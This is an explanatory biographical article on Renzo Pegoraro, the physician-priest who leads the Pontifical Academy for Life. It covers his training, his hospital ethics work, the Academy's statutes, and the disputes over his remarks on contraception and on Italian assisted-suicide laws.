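# Renzo Pegoraro: physician, priest, bioethicist and president of the Pontifical Academy for Life

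## Medical training, priesthood and the offices he has held

Renzo Pegoraro, born in Padua, Italy, on 4 June 1959, is a Catholic archbishop and bioethicist who trained as a physician. Since 27 May 2025 he has been president of the Pontifical Academy for Life ("the Academy"), the Vatican body that Pope John Paul II founded in 1994 to study and defend human life and the dignity of the person. Before that he was its chancellor, the second-ranking officer, for almost fourteen years.

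### From medicine to the priesthood

Pegoraro graduated from the University of Padua on 12 November 1985, aged 26, with a degree in what the official CV in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2025) calls "medicine and surgery". This is the usual name for the Italian medical degree and does not mean he is a surgeon. He then entered the seminary and became a priest of the diocese of Padua on 11 June 1989. He continued his studies in Rome, where he took a licentiate in moral theology, a church degree one step below the doctorate, at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 1990, and then an advanced diploma in bioethics at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart.

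Pegoraro did at least some unpaid work as a doctor. Father Roberto Ravazzolo, a seminary classmate, now directs the Opera della Provvidenza di Sant'Antonio (OPSA), a large Catholic residential centre just outside Padua. In the Diocesi di Padova's press release *Ordinazione episcopale di mons. Renzo Pegoraro* (2026), he recalled that Pegoraro used to come to OPSA "as a doctor" in his seminary years, volunteering to help look after the residents. Two Catholic news sites repeat this. InfoVaticana's *Parolin orders bishop for Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy* (2026) describes him as a volunteer physician at a centre that serves around 600 people with disabilities and special needs, and Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin ordains Pontifical Academy for Life's president to the episcopate* mentions voluntary medical care. Both articles appeared four days after the press release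 and add nothing to Ravazzolo's account of Pegoraro's work there, so they are probably not independent sources.

Neither the Vatican's CV of Pegoraro nor the fuller career profile in the Diocesi di Padova's *Nomina episcopale per mons. Renzo Pegoraro* (2026) lists a clinical post. In July 2025, in Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, an interviewer asked him how he balanced his "clinical experience" with ethical reasoning. He replied that medical expertise is "a great help" in understanding scientific findings and the ethical problems they bring, and that one also needs to be aware of the questions sick people ask, but he described no patients of his own. This evidence suggests that he is a medically trained priest who went into ethics early rather than after working as a clinician.

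He stayed involved with hospitals. According to the Diocesi di Padova, he chaired several ethics committees in Padua and Rome, which review research on patients or advise on difficult cases, and from 2000 to 2002 he sat on the Consiglio Superiore di Sanità, the Italian health ministry's expert advisory council. He still chairs the ethics committee at OPSA. He also taught, worked at the Fondazione Lanza, an ethics centre in Padua, and served as president of two European societies. As a priest, he continued to help on Sundays and feast days in parishes such as Altichiero, Polverara and Rossano Veneto.

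### What the Academy is and who runs it

John Paul II established the Academy on 11 February 1994 by the decree *Vitae Mysterium* ("the mystery of life"). According to the Catholic news site Aleteia (2026), he did so with Jérôme Lejeune, a French geneticist who specialised in Down syndrome and became the Academy's first president. Its current statutes, which Pope Leo XIV approved in February 2026, are set out in the Holy See Press Office's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). Most of the wording is unchanged from Pope Francis's *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2016).

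Under both texts, the Academy exists to defend and promote the value of human life and the dignity of the person. It studies problems about human life across several disciplines and trains people in a "culture of life", with full respect for the Magisterium, the official teaching of the pope and bishops. It also reports its main findings to church leaders, medical and health institutions, the media and the public. The statutes describe this work as mainly scientific and do not empower the Academy to define doctrine, so a paper it publishes is not, by itself, Church teaching.

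Under Francis's statutes, the Academy's concern with "life" includes the care of human dignity at every age, respect between the sexes and between generations, and a "human ecology" that seeks a balance between the person and the rest of creation. Leo's statutes keep all of this. The Academy holds a General Assembly every year, convenes working groups, studies national laws and international health policy, publishes, organises conferences and runs courses in bioethics. It also offers to work with non-Catholic and non-Christian doctors and researchers, so long as they accept the inviolability of human life from conception to natural death.

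People can belong to the Academy in five ways, the last of them new in 2026:

| Category | Who appoints | Term | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | The pope, after hearing the Governing Council | Five years, renewable | At most 70 people; renewal possible until age 80 |
| Honorary members | The pope | None stated | For academicians with a particular tie to the Academy |
| Corresponding members | The Governing Council | Five years | Two further terms |
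| Young researchers | The Governing Council | Five years | One further term; maximum age 35 |
| Supporters | The Governing Council, with clearance from the Secretariat of State | Three years | Two further consecutive terms |

Members come from medicine, biology, theology, philosophy, law and other fields, and can be appointed regardless of religion. But new members must commit to promoting and defending principles about the value of life "interpreted in a way consistent with the Magisterium". The Academy can withdraw the title from anyone who publicly and deliberately acts or speaks in a way that clearly contradicts those principles. A member who misses the General Assembly without good reason more than twice in five years automatically loses the seat, and one who takes political office may not use the title while in office. Francis's version of the membership rules was disputed, and Leo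 left it unchanged.

The pope appoints both the president and the chancellor of the Academy. The president represents the Academy officially, directs all its activities and answers for them to the pope. He also chairs the Governing Council, sets its agenda and carries out its decisions. The chancellor works with the president in running the Academy and may represent it in the president's name. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo appoints new head at divided Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025) calls the chancellor the "de facto second-in-command", which is roughly accurate. This matters in judging Pegoraro's record as chancellor, because he shared in the management, but under the 2016 rules the president had to answer to the pope for what the Academy did.

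Alongside these two, the Governing Council has six councillors, whom the pope names. Four come from the ordinary members, the Vatican department for laity, family and life proposes a fifth, and the sixth is the head of the John Paul II institute for studies on marriage and family in Rome. The statutes also provide for an ecclesiastical adviser to ensure that the Academy's pronouncements conform to Catholic doctrine. The post stays vacant whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric, presumably because he can do the checking himself, though the statutes don't assign the task to anyone else by name. Pegoraro is a priest, so his holding either office has been enough to keep the post vacant since the rule took effect in 2017.

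Aleteia called the 2026 revisions marginal, and a comparison of the two texts supports that. The main change is the addition of supporters, who must share the Academy's aims and contribute to its work "with their support". The text doesn't specify whether this means money, expertise or influence. Only new academicians are bound by the undertaking about the Magisterium. The president may now ask anyone who belongs to the Academy for special help, whereas Francis's text mentioned only members. The yearly accounts now go to the office that administers the Holy See's property instead of the Secretariat for the Economy.

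According to the Vatican bulletin, Leo signed the new statutes on 27 February 2026, and the press office published them on 28 February, with immediate effect. The Padua diocese cites the publication date, while Aleteia's article of 3 March gives both. Francis had signed his statutes on 18 October 2016, and they came into force on 1 January 2017. Each pope approved his text for five years.

### Chancellor, president, archbishop

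Benedict XVI gave Pegoraro his first Vatican appointment, as chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life. His CV dates the appointment from 1 September 2011, and the Holy See Press Office (2011) announced it in its bulletin of 12 September. The academy's president at the time was Monsignor Ignacio Carrasco de Paula, a Spanish priest and psychiatrist. Francis, who became pope in 2013, replaced Carrasco de Paula with Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia in 2016 and rewrote the academy's statutes the same year, but kept Pegoraro as chancellor. Pegoraro served for about five years under Carrasco de Paula and almost nine under Paglia, and was still chancellor when Francis died in April 2025.

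Paglia stepped down after turning 80 in April 2025. He had offered his resignation at 75, as canon law requires of bishops, but Francis had asked him to stay until 80, Cindy Wooden reported in *Pope names priest president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*. Leo XIV, elected on 8 May, named Pegoraro president on 27 May, and the appointment drew mixed reactions in a divided Academy. When Catholic News Service asked what the pope had told him about priorities, Pegoraro said the recommendation was to "continue the work of discussion and dialogue" with experts from various disciplines. The subjects he listed included the beginning and end of life, the environment, fairness in health systems and the right to care.

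He is not the first physician to lead the Academy. Asked about this in the same interview, he named Lejeune, whom he called "a scientist of the highest class", and Carrasco de Paula, president from 2010 to 2016. Carrasco de Paula is the closer precedent because, like Pegoraro, he was a priest with a medical degree and, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope appoints priest-doctor as president of Pontifical Academy for Life*, was serving as chancellor when Benedict XVI promoted him. Pegoraro worked beside him after the promotion.

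For his first ten months as president, Pegoraro remained a priest with the honorary title of monsignor. The president need not be a bishop or even a cleric; Lejeune was a layman. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026) records that Leo appointed Pegoraro titular bishop of Gabi, with the personal title of archbishop, on 25 March 2026. A titular bishop has no diocese to govern. Because every Catholic bishop receives a see, the Church gives him the name of a former diocese that survives only as a title, in this case Gabii, an ancient town east of Rome. The "personal" title means that the rank of archbishop belongs to Pegoraro, not to the see. His job did not change. The following month, rosary.team's *Pope Leo names Father Andrea Ciucci chancellor of Pontifical Academy for Life* reported that Ciucci, a Milanese priest with a doctorate in the philosophy of religion,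 had been appointed to Pegoraro's former post of chancellor.

Pegoraro responded to the nomination the same day in a signed statement issued by the Pontifical Academy for Life (2026). He called himself a son of the city and Church of Padua, where "I became a doctor and a priest" and where, he wrote, God led him to learn to care for people wounded "in body and in soul". The statement presents the two callings as one education in caring for people. He took as his motto a line from John's Gospel about having life in abundance, which he said had accompanied him throughout his life. He cited Francis on the dangers that indifference, violence, war and unjust inequality pose to human life, and quoted Leo on a widespread loss of trust in life and on the courage it takes to live and to bring new life into the world. The statement does not mention abortion, euthanasia or any other medical practice.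 That is a noticeable choice of emphasis for someone in his post, although a short note of thanks need not set out a programme.

Pegoraro was ordained a bishop on 21 June 2026 in the church at OPSA, where he had volunteered as a seminarian, in Sarmeola di Rubano on the outskirts of Padua. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, presided. The diocese had announced that Paglia, Pegoraro's predecessor, and Bishop Claudio Cipolla of Padua would be the co-ordaining bishops. The heads of Padua's main hospital and the local health authority had accepted invitations.

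In his homily, *Omelia ordinazione episcopale S.E. Mons. Renzo Pegoraro*, Parolin (2026) emphasized the setting, saying that the Academy promotes life through research and OPSA does so by caring for its residents, "almost two sides of the same coin". He also told Pegoraro that the Academy's work would require him to defend life with intelligence and frankness, without fear of opposition, and always to encourage dialogue and collaboration.

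## Ethics training in hospitals: Padua and the European networks

Before he became chancellor, Pegoraro worked mainly in Padua, where much of his work addressed the fact that many hospital staff face ethical questions every day with little training in ethics. He was based at the Fondazione Lanza, a centre for study, research and training in ethics. Catholic Studies Database's *Fondazione Lanza* lists health, ecology, the economy and politics among the centre's fields, and the Bishop of Padua as the centre's link to the Church. The centre still works across that range. Its *Custodire la casa comune* (2025), for example, is the programme of two seminars on "integral ecology", Pope Francis's term for treating environmental and social problems together.

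The Diocesi di Padova dates Pegoraro's time at the Fondazione Lanza from 1994 to 2015, first as secretary general and then as scientific director. Another biography gives 1993 as the starting year. He was no longer secretary general by March 2013, when the foundation's *Per una etica civile* (2013), a conference programme, listed Lorenzo Biagi in that post. The Catholic Studies Database calls Pegoraro "Presidente", but the diocese doesn't list that title, and it is probably used loosely.

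He taught bioethics at the Theological Faculty of Triveneto, in north-eastern Italy, from 1994 to 2022, continuing for more than a decade after he joined the Academy. Since 2000 he has also been professor of nursing ethics at the Bambino Gesù, the Holy See's children's hospital in Rome. He chaired ethics committees, including one at a regional cancer centre from 1994 and the research ethics committee of Padua's medical centre from 1998.

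### The European Hospital-Based Bioethics Program

The best-documented project of his Padua years is the European Hospital-Based Bioethics Program (EHBP). The Fondazione Lanza proposed it with colleagues at Padua's university hospital, and the European Commission funded it from 2002 under the Fifth Framework Programme, the EU's research programme of the time. Universities had put a good deal of effort into teaching ethics to students, above all medical students. They had done much less for people already at work, particularly nurses and other non-medical staff. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, sets out four steps:

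1. Survey the courses that hospitals in western and eastern Europe already ran.
2. Design a basic bioethics course.
3. Test it in the participating countries.
4. Validate the model and produce a textbook.

*Hospital based Bioethics* (Pegoraro, Putoto and Wray, 2007), the textbook that resulted from the project, lists ten participating countries: France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. The CORDIS entry also gives ten. The figure of nine that sometimes appears probably leaves out Italy, which led the project.

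The countries were chosen partly to support clinical ethics in the central and eastern European states then applying to join the EU, and four of the ten partners joined on 1 May 2004. Two weeks earlier, Pegoraro and his Padua colleague Andrea Semplicini ran a morning workshop on the project. Its programme, ESCI's *European Hospital(-Based) Bioethics Program* (2004), paired survey results from Poland and Germany, and a talk from Cardiff on training in western Europe with one from Vilnius on training in the east.

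The survey found that hospital training in bioethics was "patchy, or in some cases almost non-existent", although many institutions said they wanted to improve it. Pegoraro and Giovanni Putoto reported the results in "Findings from a European survey on current bioethics training activities in hospitals", listed in Springer Medicine's *Issue 1/2007*.

The partners then wrote an outline course, tried it out in the participating countries and turned the teaching material into the book. Eleven authors wrote its nine chapters. Each chapter has learning objectives, case studies and discussion questions, so a hospital teacher can use it on its own. The editors wanted a European perspective, which they thought the bioethics literature often lacked. Marc Guerrier's chapter on principles, for example, begins with the four that the American authors Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard: autonomy,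 beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. It then presents a newer European list of autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability, which takes more account of patients who can't make choices for themselves.

Pegoraro's chapter, written with Putoto and Semplicini, is about who gets treatment when a health system can't pay for everything; others wrote the chapters on abortion and euthanasia. According to the contents list from Pegoraro and colleagues, the chapter separates three levels of rationing, "macro, meso and micro", which run from the health system through the hospital to the doctor with a single patient. It covers technical criteria for rationing, then criteria of fair distribution, then theories of justice. A section on the "conflicts and limits" of philosophical approaches follows, and then one on the importance of an "ethico-procedural approach". The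 order suggests the familiar argument that people who disagree about what justice requires may still agree on a fair way of deciding. The international examples include the Oregon Plan, under which the US state ranked treatments and, for patients on public insurance, paid only for those above a cut-off line.

It is hard to say how much good the programme did. The preface reports that the partners tested and evaluated the course, but it gives no results on what staff learned or how they treated patients afterwards.

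### What doctors wanted

While the EHBP was under way, Pegoraro also worked on a survey that asked doctors about their own hard cases. For *Ethical difficulties in clinical practice* (2007), Hurst, Perrier and colleagues randomly selected 400 general practitioners and general internists in each of four countries, Italy, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. Pegoraro was the third of eight authors and the only one based in Italy. The team posted the questionnaire between February 2003 and June 2004 and received 656 replies, a response rate of 43%.

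Almost every respondent had met at least one of the listed difficulties in the previous two years. The commonest were patients whose ability to decide was impaired or uncertain (94.8%), disagreement among caregivers (81.2%) and limits on treatment at the end of life (79.3%). Countries differed more over which problem was hardest:

| Country | Most often named as hardest | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Euthanasia or assisted suicide (35.2%) | Whether to disclose a diagnosis (21.5%) |
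| Norway | Euthanasia or assisted suicide (14.9%) | Impaired capacity to decide, and limiting life-sustaining treatment (13.1% each) |
| Switzerland | Euthanasia or assisted suicide (35.5%) | Disagreement among caregivers (14.8%) |
| UK | Disagreement among caregivers (27.7%) | Euthanasia or assisted suicide (21.4%) |

The Italian worry about whether to tell patients what they have stands out. In Switzerland only 5.5% called it the hardest problem.

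The researchers then asked each doctor to recall a recent difficult case and say what would have helped. Answers were similar across countries, and 81% of respondents picked at least one kind of help. Nearly half (47.5%) would have liked professional reassurance that the decision was correct, and 41.1% wanted someone who could give specific advice. Only 17.6% had access to ethics consultation for individual cases. Hurst and colleagues concluded that ethics support services would not need a radically different structure in each country. A common European course rests on a similar assumption.

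Other results give less support to a programme built on a course and a textbook. Ethics literature was the least popular form of help, at 20.9%, and the doctors seem to have preferred consulting a colleague to reading. Doctors with ethics training were not significantly more satisfied with how their case had ended, nor significantly less likely to want help with it. This doesn't prove that training fails, because the survey didn't measure the quality of the training, and better-trained doctors may notice more problems. Doctors who felt confident about their knowledge of ethics did ask for less help, though they weren't necessarily more competent.

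The survey relied on doctors' own reports, and those who cared about ethics may have been more likely to reply. The researchers calculated that in the worst case, where none of the doctors who didn't reply had ever faced an ethical difficulty, the share who had would fall to 41%. They also warned against applying the results to other specialties or to countries with different histories or health systems, such as those of central and eastern Europe, home to four of the EHBP's ten partners.

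Later work supports the second warning. Różyńska, Zawiła-Niedźwiecki and colleagues surveyed 521 Polish physicians for *Tough Clinical Decisions* (2022). These physicians reported difficulties less often than their foreign peers and named different ones, such as patients asking for treatment they didn't medically need. In Slovenia, *The first nationwide study on facing and solving ethical dilemmas* found that 69.7% of physicians reported dilemmas over waiting times, which the earlier questionnaire did not include.

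### Ethics committees and the clinical ethicist

Doctors in Italy who want advice on a patient often find that the ethics committee was set up to review clinical trials. In *I comitati etici per la pratica clinica presi sul serio* ("Clinical ethics committees taken seriously"), Enrico Furlan (2025), a moral philosopher at the University of Padua, writes that most people in Italy, including lawmakers, think this is what an ethics committee is for. He traces the problem to 1992, when Italy's National Bioethics Committee, a public advisory body, recommended that local committees both review trials and advise on patient cases. By 1997 the National Committee could see why this worked badly. Trial protocols took up all the local committees' time, and the two jobs required different expertise and procedures, because a trial review follows a set structure and ends in a binding decision, while a case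 discussion is looser and ends in advice.

The national committee called for separate bodies in 2001 and again pressed for laws on clinical committees in 2017. A few regions, including Pegoraro's own Veneto, split the work. Furlan reports that parliament has still not regulated clinical committees and that most regions have no standalone ones.

Pegoraro's published criticism, in a paper he wrote with three researchers at the University of Insubria in northern Italy, is narrower. *Certification and evaluation of the clinical ethics consultant. A proposal for Italy* (Picozzi, Gasparetto and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways for a hospital to get advice on cases. Advice can be the main job of a permanently employed ethics consultant, but for a committee it is "peripheral/ancillary and limited in time". Pegoraro and his colleagues argued that Italy had so little experience of ethics consultation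 that it should try single consultants, small teams and full committees before settling on a model.

They compare the clinical ethicist to a medical specialist whom colleagues call in for an opinion. The ethicist helps doctors, patients and families identify and resolve a moral conflict, and also teaches staff, drafts guidelines and does research. They want ethicists to prove their competence because the advice affects patients. They think an ethics consultant should have led or co-led real consultations, just as a surgeon qualifies partly by taking a growing share in real operations.

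Picozzi and colleagues considered German and American models for the test. Germany's academy for ethics in medicine sets different requirements for consultants, coordinators and trainers. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities favours a single standard and a portfolio that includes six detailed case discussions and six shorter ones. They preferred the American approach because it is flexible about a candidate's background. Their Italian version would give equal weight to education, training and hands-on experience, with a national examination before a board made up mostly of experienced consultants. A degree in philosophy, law or medicine would not by itself qualify a candidate. An advanced course in bioethics might not be enough either, so Pegoraro's advanced diploma might not have qualified him without casework.

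Critics of certification have two main complaints. The first is that a standard test would squeeze out the variety of backgrounds and moral outlooks among consultants. The proposal's answer is that medicine also has rival schools and still examines its practitioners. The second complaint is that a certificate would give "ethics experts" an authority over moral questions that nobody should have. The analogy with surgery doesn't really answer this, since people who disagree about euthanasia also disagree about what would count as getting it right. The proposal only partly addresses this complaint, by requiring candidates to show that they can handle different moral convictions in a pluralistic society.

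Picozzi and colleagues are more uneasy about how the American code for ethics consultants treats conscience. The code puts professional duty first when it conflicts with a consultant's own conscience. They see an advantage in this, because others can check whether someone has kept to a professional standard. But they fear it may endanger the value of "acting consistently with one's own deepest moral convictions", and they leave the conflict unresolved.

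A certificate is of limited use if there are no posts for the people who hold it. Raimondi, Refolo and Spagnolo (2024), in *The current scenario of clinical ethics in Italy*, found that 55.4% of respondents had no standard procedure for ethical dilemmas and that 53.3% worked in institutions without regular training on them. The EHBP had set out to change a similar situation two decades earlier.

### The European societies

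Pegoraro also led two European associations. The European Society for Philosophy of Medicine and Healthcare brings philosophers and clinicians together to discuss the ideas behind medical practice. He sat on its executive board from 1998 to 2013 and was president from 2005 to 2007. At its conference in Helsinki in August 2006, he gave a paper on the definition of death, "between science and humanities". Doctors can establish that a brain has stopped working, but whether the person is then dead is partly a philosophical question.

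From 2010 to 2013, Pegoraro was president of the European Association of Centres of Medical Ethics (EACME), a network of institutions. Nicoli, Ferioli and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing dialogue to bridge the gaps in Bioethics*, date its official start to 2 December 1986, when representatives of six centres met in Lyon. Because so many of the original board members were clergymen, the association stressed from the start that it was open to different moral views. It grew in the 1990s as centres worked together on EU-funded projects, of which the EHBP is a later example. It now has about 60 members, holds an annual conference and runs an exchange programme.

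For almost two years Pegoraro was both president of this pluralist network and chancellor of the Academy. Little is on record about what he did as president of either association. He remained involved with EACME and chaired the opening plenary session, on dialogue in bioethics, at its 2022 conference in Varese.

### Medicine and the arts

The textbook *Introduction to Medical Humanities* (Pegoraro, Caenazzo and Mariani, 2022) uses literature, art and history to train health workers. It collects chapters by scholars from several fields on how people experience illness, disability and care. Its intended readers include students of medicine and nursing, but also of theology and the history of art.

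The book argues that medicine has come to depend so heavily on technology that it neglects its relationship with the arts, and that biology alone can't fully explain illness. A scan that locates a tumour doesn't show what the patient fears, but a novel or a painting may help a nurse to ask. The publisher's description also cites the history of Padua, where Galileo taught for eighteen years, Giotto and Donatello worked, and a religious tradition of charity shaped the hospital. That history makes Padua a good place to teach the subject, but it is weak evidence that studying art makes people better at caring for patients.

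## Contraception, assisted suicide and the direction of the Academy

Disagreement is more awkward at the Academy than it was in the European associations that Pegoraro led, where it was normal, because Academy members undertake to promote the value of life in line with Church teaching. Many of the Academy's recent quarrels go back to 2016, when Francis rewrote its statutes and put Paglia in charge. Critics have held Pegoraro, as Paglia's chancellor, partly responsible ever since.

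### The 2016 reform and global bioethics

Under the new statutes, 172 members lost their seats, though some could be reappointed, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV taps Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro for presidency of Pontifical Academy* (2025). People of any religion could now join. New members no longer had to sign a declaration promising to defend life in conformity with the Magisterium, although the statutes kept that duty.

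Critics objected most to some of the new members. The Catholic Herald noted that one of them, Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, had publicly supported abortion and condemned the US Supreme Court's decision to overrule *Roe v. Wade*. Judie Brown, a former member who heads the American Life League, called the 2022 appointments an "outrage" at a body founded to fight abortion. Other former members had already set up a rival body, the John Paul II Academy for Human Life and the Family, in 2017. Under the statutes, neither Paglia nor Pegoraro could appoint anyone on his own, though the Register attributes the disputed appointments to them.

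Pegoraro defended the change in a television interview in May 2026, Gervasini reported in *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*. He counted two Jewish members, one Muslim and two Greek Orthodox, and said that they accept "the basic values concerning human life" and agree with Catholic teaching on these topics. That is a good answer to anyone who objects to members of other faiths, but it doesn't address the complaint about abortion, and Mazzucato's public statements are hard to reconcile with it.

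Critics also thought the Academy was drifting from its original subject. Pegoraro doesn't deny that the subject has widened. In *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI*, the Religion News Service's report on his appointment, he said that abortion and euthanasia are two challenges facing the Church, "but there are also others". Francis called the wider approach "global bioethics". Pegoraro explained it as bringing bioethics into the places where people live and taking account of the "environment, economic and social factors that influence life and health". On this view, bioethics covers polluted water and unaffordable clinics as much as bedside decisions.

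Pegoraro also told RNS that autonomy, the patient's right to decide, "must be recognized and respected" but is "relational", because people are responsible for one another's health and for those who are suffering. On this view, a patient's choice is never entirely private, since it depends partly on how others have treated that patient. This idea shapes his thinking about assisted suicide. If someone asks to die because he feels he is a burden, Pegoraro responds by asking who made him feel that way and what they could do about it.

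### The remark on contraception

In July 2022 the Academy published *Theological Ethics of Life*, a book that grew out of discussions at earlier meetings. Some theologians in the book distinguished a moral norm, such as the ban on contraception, from its application to a particular couple. The Catholic Herald reported that some contributors seemed to think couples might in certain circumstances be justified in using contraception or artificial reproduction. Some academicians complained that a hand-picked group had drafted the book and that conservative members had not taken part or had walked out. In August the Academy's Twitter account suggested that *Humanae Vitae*, Pope Paul VI's 1968 encyclical against contraception, was not infallible teaching. Late in the year, defenders of the encyclical held a conference in Rome.

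Francis Rocca covered that conference for *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2022 and asked Pegoraro for his view. Snow reproduces his answer in *Pope Leo XIV appoints new Pontifical Academy for Life president*. "The letter of the law can change," Pegoraro told Rocca, though only to "deepen its meaning and promote the values at stake". He said the rule against contraception points to values that couples must preserve, but a family's situation may involve other values worth protecting. For example, he said, contraception might be permissible where a couple faced "a conflict between the need to avoid pregnancy for medical reasons" and keeping up their sexual relationship.

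The example is narrower than some of the headlines, but it goes beyond *Humanae Vitae*. Paul VI held that sex in marriage has two meanings, the union of the couple and openness to children, and that the couple may not deliberately separate them. He allowed treatment for a disease even when it causes infertility, as cancer surgery may. Pegoraro's case is different. If a woman's heart condition made pregnancy dangerous, for instance, a contraceptive would not treat her heart, and she would take it in order to avoid conceiving. Paul VI's answer for such a couple was to have sex only on the infertile days of the cycle. Pegoraro's mention of the couple's sex life suggests that he thinks this is sometimes too much to expect of them.

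The disagreement is about why contraception is prohibited. Paul VI taught that it is wrong in itself, in which case no competing value can make it right. Pegoraro's example makes sense if the rule exists to protect certain values, which a couple may have to weigh against others. He described this as deepening the law rather than invalidating it. Under the Church's present teaching, it looks more like an exception, which the encyclical doesn't provide for.

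Neither Pegoraro's own remark nor the book, which was the work of its contributors, changed Church teaching. But the remark still drew attention when Pope Leo XIV made him president in 2025. The Catholic bioethicist Charlie Camosy asked for prayers for "a changed mind and heart". The Register asked Pegoraro whether he still held his 2022 positions and had received no reply by the time it published.

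### Assisted suicide in Italy

Helping someone to commit suicide is a crime in Italy. In September 2019 the Constitutional Court made an exception, in what became judgment 242/2019. Pegoraro (2025), in *Stare accanto nel fine vita* ("Staying close at the end of life"), the slides for a talk he gave that November, lists its conditions. A helper escapes punishment if the patient:

- depends on life-sustaining treatment;
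- has an irreversible illness;
- finds the resulting suffering intolerable;
- can make free and informed decisions.

The local ethics committee, the kind of body Pegoraro used to chair in Padua, must also give an opinion. The Court did not oblige anyone to help, as the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica pointed out. The Court also called on Parliament to legislate.

Parliament still hasn't done so, but Tuscany, Sardinia and Emilia-Romagna have passed their own laws on how health services should handle requests. On 2 September 2026 Veneto, Pegoraro's home region, became the fourth region to do so, by 32 votes to 14 with five abstentions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Vatican on end-of-life care* describes the procedure there. Each local health authority sets up a committee of volunteers from its staff, including a palliative care specialist and a bioethicist. If the committee overrules the palliative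 care specialist, it must explain why in detail. The case then goes to an ethics committee. A patient who gets approval must take the drug unaided, and the region pays the costs.

Pegoraro first entered this debate in February 2022, in an interview with the French Catholic newspaper *La Croix*. Parliament was considering a bill on assisted suicide, while campaigners wanted a referendum to abolish most penalties for killing a person who consents. He said that neither option "represents the Catholic position" and that the ideal would be to prohibit both. But he expected some law to pass, and he thought assisted suicide was "the one that most restricts abuses" because of the Court's four conditions. "It is a question of seeing which law can limit evil," he said. Cardinal Willem Eijk, a physician and a member of the Academy, replied that there is "no significant moral difference" between assisted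 suicide and voluntary euthanasia. Pegoraro could accept that, since he was comparing the safeguards in two possible laws, not the morality of the two acts.

Pegoraro took the same position in an interview with *La Repubblica* on 6 July 2025, weeks after he became president. Fontana (2025), in *Suicidio assistito, con Pegoraro alla PAV prosegue la linea Paglia*, quotes the interview at length to attack it. Pegoraro called assisted suicide "always a defeat" for the patient, the family, medicine and society. He also said that in a pluralist and partly secular society people would have to talk, find "mediations", and agree on protections for the sick and on good palliative care. Fontana replied that dialogue makes sense among people who already share the principle that human life is not ours to dispose of. Without that shared principle, he argued, calling for dialogue on the eve of a parliamentary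 debate means accepting an unjust law in advance.

Two Catholic groups, the network Ditelo sui tetti and the Centro Studi Livatino, worried that when Pegoraro said he didn't want private providers to profit from assisted suicide, he had left open the possibility of the public health service providing it. In a joint statement published in Prima Pagina News' *Fine vita, associazioni a Mons. Pegoraro* (2025), they called this an even worse prospect, because a health service exists to treat people in every condition. They shared his concern about private clinics but wanted to address it by keeping assistance unlawful.

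Pegoraro's slides from that November are much more conventional. In them he rejects two ways of avoiding death: denial, which leads doctors to prolong life by every possible means, and control, which leads to euthanasia and assisted suicide. He proposes "accompaniment" instead, meaning pain relief, honest conversation, spiritual support and company. He says staff should "decode" a request to die rather than take it at face value. He concludes that good care can change the demand for euthanasia, but that this will take cultural and organisational effort.

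### The "imperfect law"

After the Veneto vote Pegoraro spoke to *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, and InfoVaticana's *El presidente de la Pontificia Academia para la Vida contempla el apoyo* (2026) describes his remarks in detail. "There is no right to assisted suicide", he said, and health workers must never cause death or help with suicide. He criticised the region for haste, though he was glad that it had to offer palliative care and psychological support. He said that some people in Veneto who had asked for assisted suicide chose to go on living with their illness once they had proper care. He wanted Italy to offer palliative care to everyone. He called for "fewer weapons and more palliative care" and told self-described defenders of life to find the money.

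One sentence caused the trouble. Asked about a national law, he said that Catholics would have to judge whether it was an "imperfect law", one they could morally consent to despite its faults, because Parliament might otherwise approve "more permissive and libertarian laws". The Catholic Herald's *Academy for Life president* put this under a headline about an "imperfect" euthanasia law, which is wrong on one point, since he was talking about assisted suicide. He also endorsed no particular bill. But he plainly thought that Catholic consent could be moral, and his argument needs four claims to get there:

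1. Assisted suicide is wrong, and nobody has a right to it.
2. Parliament may soon pass a permissive law.
3. Catholic support for a narrower law would help to prevent this.
4. Supporting the narrower law for that reason limits an evil and does not approve it.

His Catholic critics agree that assisted suicide is wrong. The prediction about Parliament is less certain. In 2022 Pegoraro thought some law was inevitable, but the Constitutional Court blocked the referendum and the bill never became law. In the *Avvenire* interview he also said that nobody could take a new law for granted, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that a bad one might pass quickly. Still, Veneto was the first region with a centre-right government to pass such a law, and it did so by a wide margin, so Catholics can't count on right-wing parties to vote these proposals down.

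As the Herald complained, he didn't explain how support for one law would stop another. A compromise might settle the question for years, or it might help campaigners seek a broader law. Experience abroad is mixed. Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and dropped that condition five years later. Since 1997, Oregon has limited its law to patients with about six months to live.

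The moral claim has a precedent in *Evangelium Vitae*, John Paul II's 1995 encyclical on the value of human life. In section 73 he taught that Catholics may never vote for a law that permits abortion or euthanasia. He then considered a legislator whose vote could put a more restrictive abortion law in place of a permissive one "already passed or ready to be voted on". A legislator who can't get rid of the permissive law altogether, and whose absolute opposition to abortion is well known, may support the restrictive law to limit the harm.

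Phil Lawler, in Catholic Culture's *A firm No to 'imperfect' proposals for euthanasia*, argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to assisted suicide. American opponents of abortion after *Roe v. Wade* started with no legal protection for the unborn, so a law that saved some of them was a gain. Laws against killing already protect the sick, and a first law on assisted suicide takes some of that protection away. In his view, anyone who votes for it declares that some killings are acceptable, even if the rejected alternative would have led to more deaths.

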